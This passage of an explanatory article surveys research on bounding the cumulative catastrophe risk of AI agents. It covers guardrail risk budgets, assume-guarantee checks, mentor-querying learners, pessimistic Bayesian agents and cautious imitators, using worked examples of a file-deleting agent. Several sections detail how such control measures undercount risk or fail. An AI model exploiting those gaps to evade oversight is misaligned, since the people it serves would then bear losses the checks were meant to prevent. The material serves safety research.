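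Blocking an action can be dangerous too. When the guardrail rejected every arm of the bandit, the episode ended at no risk. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The risk of using the backup has to count toward the same risk budget, and the guardrail has to check before each step that the backup will still work afterwards.

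### Cumulative limits in recent systems

TAS, a 2026 system by Pan and colleagues, limits each workflow's cumulative risk to 20 points. It checks the worst possible outputs against the remaining points but subtracts only the score of the output the agent actually produces, so it doesn't count all the risk it allows toward the limit.

Suppose an action has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous output that scores 10 points and otherwise produces a harmless output that scores half a point. If TAS rates the worst case at 10 points, the agent can take this action up to 21 times, because each harmless output uses so little of the budget. The chance of at least one dangerous output is then 66%. To limit that chance, TAS would have to count each action's risk against the budget before the result is known.

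In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine probabilities across three layers of checks. The first layer checks whether a plan fits the user's intentions and the rules, the second whether conditions allow it, and the third whether the system carries it out safely. They use the chain rule to multiply the layers' probabilities, so the result holds even if more than one layer relies on the same language model.

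If each of these probabilities is 99.9%, a single plan is safe with probability 99.7%. An agent that carries out 1,000 plans, each with this probability of being safe given that the earlier ones were, has only about a 5% chance of completing them all safely. The architecture can also limit how long the agent runs before a checkpoint, but if the checkpoint approves the next stretch without counting the risk already taken, the agent is allowed the same amount of risk again. Bensalem and colleagues add that the probabilities need new estimates whenever the developer updates or replaces the language model.

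## Can an agent's risk fall fast enough that the total stays bounded?

In theory, an agent's risk can fall fast enough to keep the total bounded if the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and learns from a mentor who is almost always safe. Researchers have proved that such an agent's total risk can stay close to the mentor's while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps. But the proofs assume conditions that deployed language-model agents mostly don't meet, such as a mentor who answers every question in time. The mentor's own mistakes also still add up.

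### Why a falling average error is not enough

Learning theory usually judges an agent by its *regret*, the gap between its results and those of a reference policy. The standard goal is for the average regret per step to go to zero. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T steps meets this goal. Over a million steps it makes 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of 0.1%. Over 100 million steps the error rate drops to 0.01%, but the number of mistakes rises to 10,000. If each mistake has a 1% chance of destroying a customer's only copy of a file, the risk of a loss at each step falls towards zero, but the sum of that risk over all steps is infinite. The chance of at least one loss is above 99.99% after the first million steps.

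Many learning algorithms also reach a low average error by trying everything, which can be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that eventually act optimally in every environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected action is better, so it has to keep exploring. Unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 every possible event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently impossible. An agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

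An agent that learns only by trial and error has to guess when one of two untested actions leads to lasting success and the other to disaster. To do better than guess, it needs information from another source.

### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent get that information from a mentor. At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ and either takes an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows which action they would take. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given no catastrophe so far. It is therefore one minus the hazard, and by the chain rule the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. The regret after T steps is

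R = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs),

with both products calculated on the inputs that the agent met. The aim is for R itself to go to zero as T grows, and not just R divided by T. The number of questions must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent becomes more independent.

The agent never observes the payoffs. In practice, people can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it must be able to apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than under the mentor's own action there by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if the mentor would delete a three-year-old draft, deleting a very similar draft is nearly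 as safe as whatever the mentor would do with the second draft.

### Why a mentor alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's worst-case regret goes to 1 if the number of questions it asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. This means the agent can be almost certain to fail, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization.

The proof uses an environment in which the mentor's rule has no pattern for the agent to learn. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section determines which action is safe there. The safe action carries no risk. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating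 local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about its neighbours.

The proof uses an intermediate number of sections, the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask about every one. But if there were as many sections as steps, a wrong action's risk would be at most L/(2T), and even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2).

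Suppose an agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps, and L is 1. There are then about 31,600 sections, and the agent asks no questions in at least 97% of them. In those sections it can only guess, so it takes the wrong action about 484,000 times. Each wrong action has a risk of about one in 126,000 on average, and never more than one in 63,000. These risks add up to 3.8, which leaves about a 2% chance of survival. With 10,000 questions in 100 million steps, the chance of survival is about four in a million.

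### Following a learned policy and asking when the input is unfamiliar

The possibility theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The class of rules "delete every file older than some cut-off" has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. For a class with finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that the inputs not cluster too heavily in any small region. For a class with finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure, the theorem holds without this requirement.

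For two actions, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues works as follows:

1. Before the run, make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At random steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. At other steps, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
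4. Look for a similar stored input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none close enough, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
5. If there is one, take the proposed action.

The second step limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the fourth limits how dangerous each one can be. The total excess risk (the agent's risk beyond the mentor's) is at most the number of mistakes times the largest excess risk per mistake. When each input is a single number, mistakes grow roughly as T^(1/3), but the excess risk per mistake shrinks as T^(−2/3). The total excess risk therefore falls as T^(−1/3), while questions grow as T^(5/6). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

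| Planned steps (T) | Mistakes | Excess risk per mistake | Total excess risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 (10% of steps) |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 32 million (3.2%) |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10 billion (1%) |

These figures measure how fast the risk falls, but not how high it is. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so multiplying by even one logarithmic factor would raise the first total from 1% to about 14%.

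The rates get much worse when inputs take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, excess risk falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). At a billion steps and n = 10, the same rough calculation gives an excess risk of 37% and questions on 61% of steps.

The method can also require a lot of computation. For a million steps with single-number inputs, the list may need up to 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about 10^28 if it is 5. The running time grows with the length of the list times the number of steps.

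### A planned horizon and an imperfect mentor

Total risk can't fall during a run, so the falling totals in the table come from separate runs with different planned lengths. The developer has to choose the planned length, T, before the run because it determines how often the agent asks at random and how close a stored input has to be. An agent set up for a million steps has no guarantee for the steps after that.

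A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), notes that standard "doubling tricks" remove the need to know T. The developer can divide the deployment into phases, each twice as long as the last, and reset the algorithm for each phase. With single-number inputs, each phase then adds about 21% less excess risk than the one before. If the first phase lasts a million steps and adds 1%, the total stays below about 5% however long the agent runs, again leaving out logarithms. However, the total no longer approaches zero as the run gets longer.

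The other limit is that the theorem measures the agent's safety only relative to the mentor's. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step has a 95% chance of failing within three million steps, and so does an agent that matches the mentor perfectly and has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid those without one.

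### What the sequel adds

The 2024 comparison uses the inputs the agent actually received, so it doesn't count harm that comes from getting into a bad situation. If the file-tidying agent switches off the backups, it is compared from then on with a mentor who also has no backups.

The sequel compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. The agent's actions can change its situation permanently, and nobody resets it. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it loses reward at every later step, and all the lost reward counts as regret. A guarantee about average regret is therefore more meaningful here than in ordinary learning theory, because one early disaster can reduce the agent's reward for almost the whole run.

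Plaut and colleagues first convert an algorithm that receives the right answer at every step into one that receives it only when it asks. They then make the algorithm ask about unfamiliar inputs, which keeps the excess risk of catastrophe low. Finally, they prove that any algorithm with this kind of safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its regret, the reward it loses relative to the mentor, is at most (T + 1) times the bound on total excess risk over T steps, so if that bound goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

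For single-number inputs, excess risk in the sequel falls roughly as T^(−1/4) over T steps, and both questions and lost reward grow as T^(3/4). At a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent would ask questions on about 3.2% of steps instead of 10%, with an excess risk of 3.2% instead of 1%. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm can require heavy computation and a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and for inputs with many dimensions the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps.

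### An agent that assumes the worst

Bayesian methods replace the measure of similarity with a prior over hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible worlds. At each step it selects the most probable worlds, just enough to cover a share β of its belief, and finds the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

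The safety proof starts from an event that has never happened, such as the deletion of the last copy of a record. Imagine a world identical to the real one, except that all reward stops once the event happens. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably always keep the imagined world on its list. Causing the event earns nothing in that world, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor. If w is the imagined world's starting weight, then

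P(the agent ever causes the event for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/w.

This limit covers an unlimited run, and developers don't have to define the event in advance. But it can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a billion, keeping the probability at or below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 billion.

The agent's hypotheses must include the real world, and the event must be simple enough to compute that they also include the imagined world. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the limit doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. The agent's probability of asking goes to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either, so a developer can't calculate how many questions to expect in the first million steps. The method is also practical only for very simple sets of possible worlds.

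The theorem covers only events that the history and the chosen action fully determine, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing data doesn't count as causing the loss. A developer could instead define the event as taking any action with at least that much risk, if that is simple enough to compute. Smaller risks would still fall outside the guarantee and could add up over repeated actions.

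### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that copies a human demonstrator instead of maximizing reward. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, chosen by the same α rule as the Bayesian guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two models. One predicts that the demonstrator will delete a file with probability 90% and archive it with probability 10%, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The agent then deletes the file with probability 60%, archives it with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%.

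As with the guardrail, the agent keeps the true model at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so questions become rarer but may never stop. For instance, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million.

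Cohen and colleagues also bound the chance of a bad event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. This bound applies to a run of a chosen length, grows with the square of that length, and is extremely loose. For a run of 1,000 steps with two possible actions, a true model that starts with half the weight, and a 99% chance of always keeping that model, the bound falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about 10^(−43,000).

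A more useful limit follows from the agent's definition if the demonstrator's hazard is at most h after every history. While the agent keeps the true model, it takes no action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking can add at most the same probability again, so the agent's hazard is at most 2h. By the union bound,

P(failure within n steps) ≤ α/w + 2nh.

If α/w is 0.5% and h is one in a billion, the limit for a million steps is 0.7%. The first term stays fixed as the run continues, but the second grows with every step because the agent takes on the demonstrator's own risk.

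In a small simulation, the agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the demonstrator. It asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the agent asked for help on roughly 4% of those. The method can therefore perform far better than its bounds suggest, at least when the true model is among those the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic in many settings. Choosing α is also as hard as it is for the guardrail, and the agent has to keep track of every model, which is feasible for half a million simple ones but not for every program that might describe a person.

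### Language-model agents and their mentors

Some parts of this theory suit language-model agents well. The theory allows for irreparable failures and doesn't require the agent to observe its own failure probability. It also requires a mentor, which is harder to provide.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the file-tidying agent make 100,000 deletions a day, or a billion in 27 years. At the idealized rate for single-number inputs, the copies would ask about 3,200 questions a day. Answering them at one minute each would be full-time work for about seven people, or about 127 people with ten-number inputs. Someone would have to be available at all hours, or the copies would have to wait for answers.

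As with the guardrail, the copies also have to share what they learn. In the idealized case, each copy that learned separately over a million steps would have an excess risk of about 1%. If they pooled their answers, the total excess risk for all 1,000 copies would be about 0.1%, with a third as many questions.

A nearly perfect mentor is even harder to find than an available one. If one in every 100,000 answers led to an irreparable loss, the 32 million answers would cause about 320 losses. Keeping the chance that the mentor's answers directly cause a loss to 1% would require at most one such answer in three billion. The agent would also repeat any systematic mistake of the mentor's in the steps where it didn't ask.

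A program could be more reliable than a person on narrow questions, such as whether a file has a verified backup. But if the program is practical to run before every deletion, the agent doesn't need to learn when to use it.

Recognizing unfamiliar situations is another obstacle. "Delete the backups" and "don't delete the backups" are almost identical as text but require opposite actions, so a useful measure of similarity has to place them far apart. Two folders can also look the same to the agent when only one has a working backup. In either case, the agent might treat a dangerous situation as familiar and not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues' theorems also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, but a company may revise its rules on which records to keep.

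*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, partly because a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and can either follow it or do nothing. The method requires that doing nothing is always safe, as leaving a file in place often is. But the agent doesn't learn from doing nothing, and the guarantee is again that average regret goes to zero, so the total harm can keep growing.
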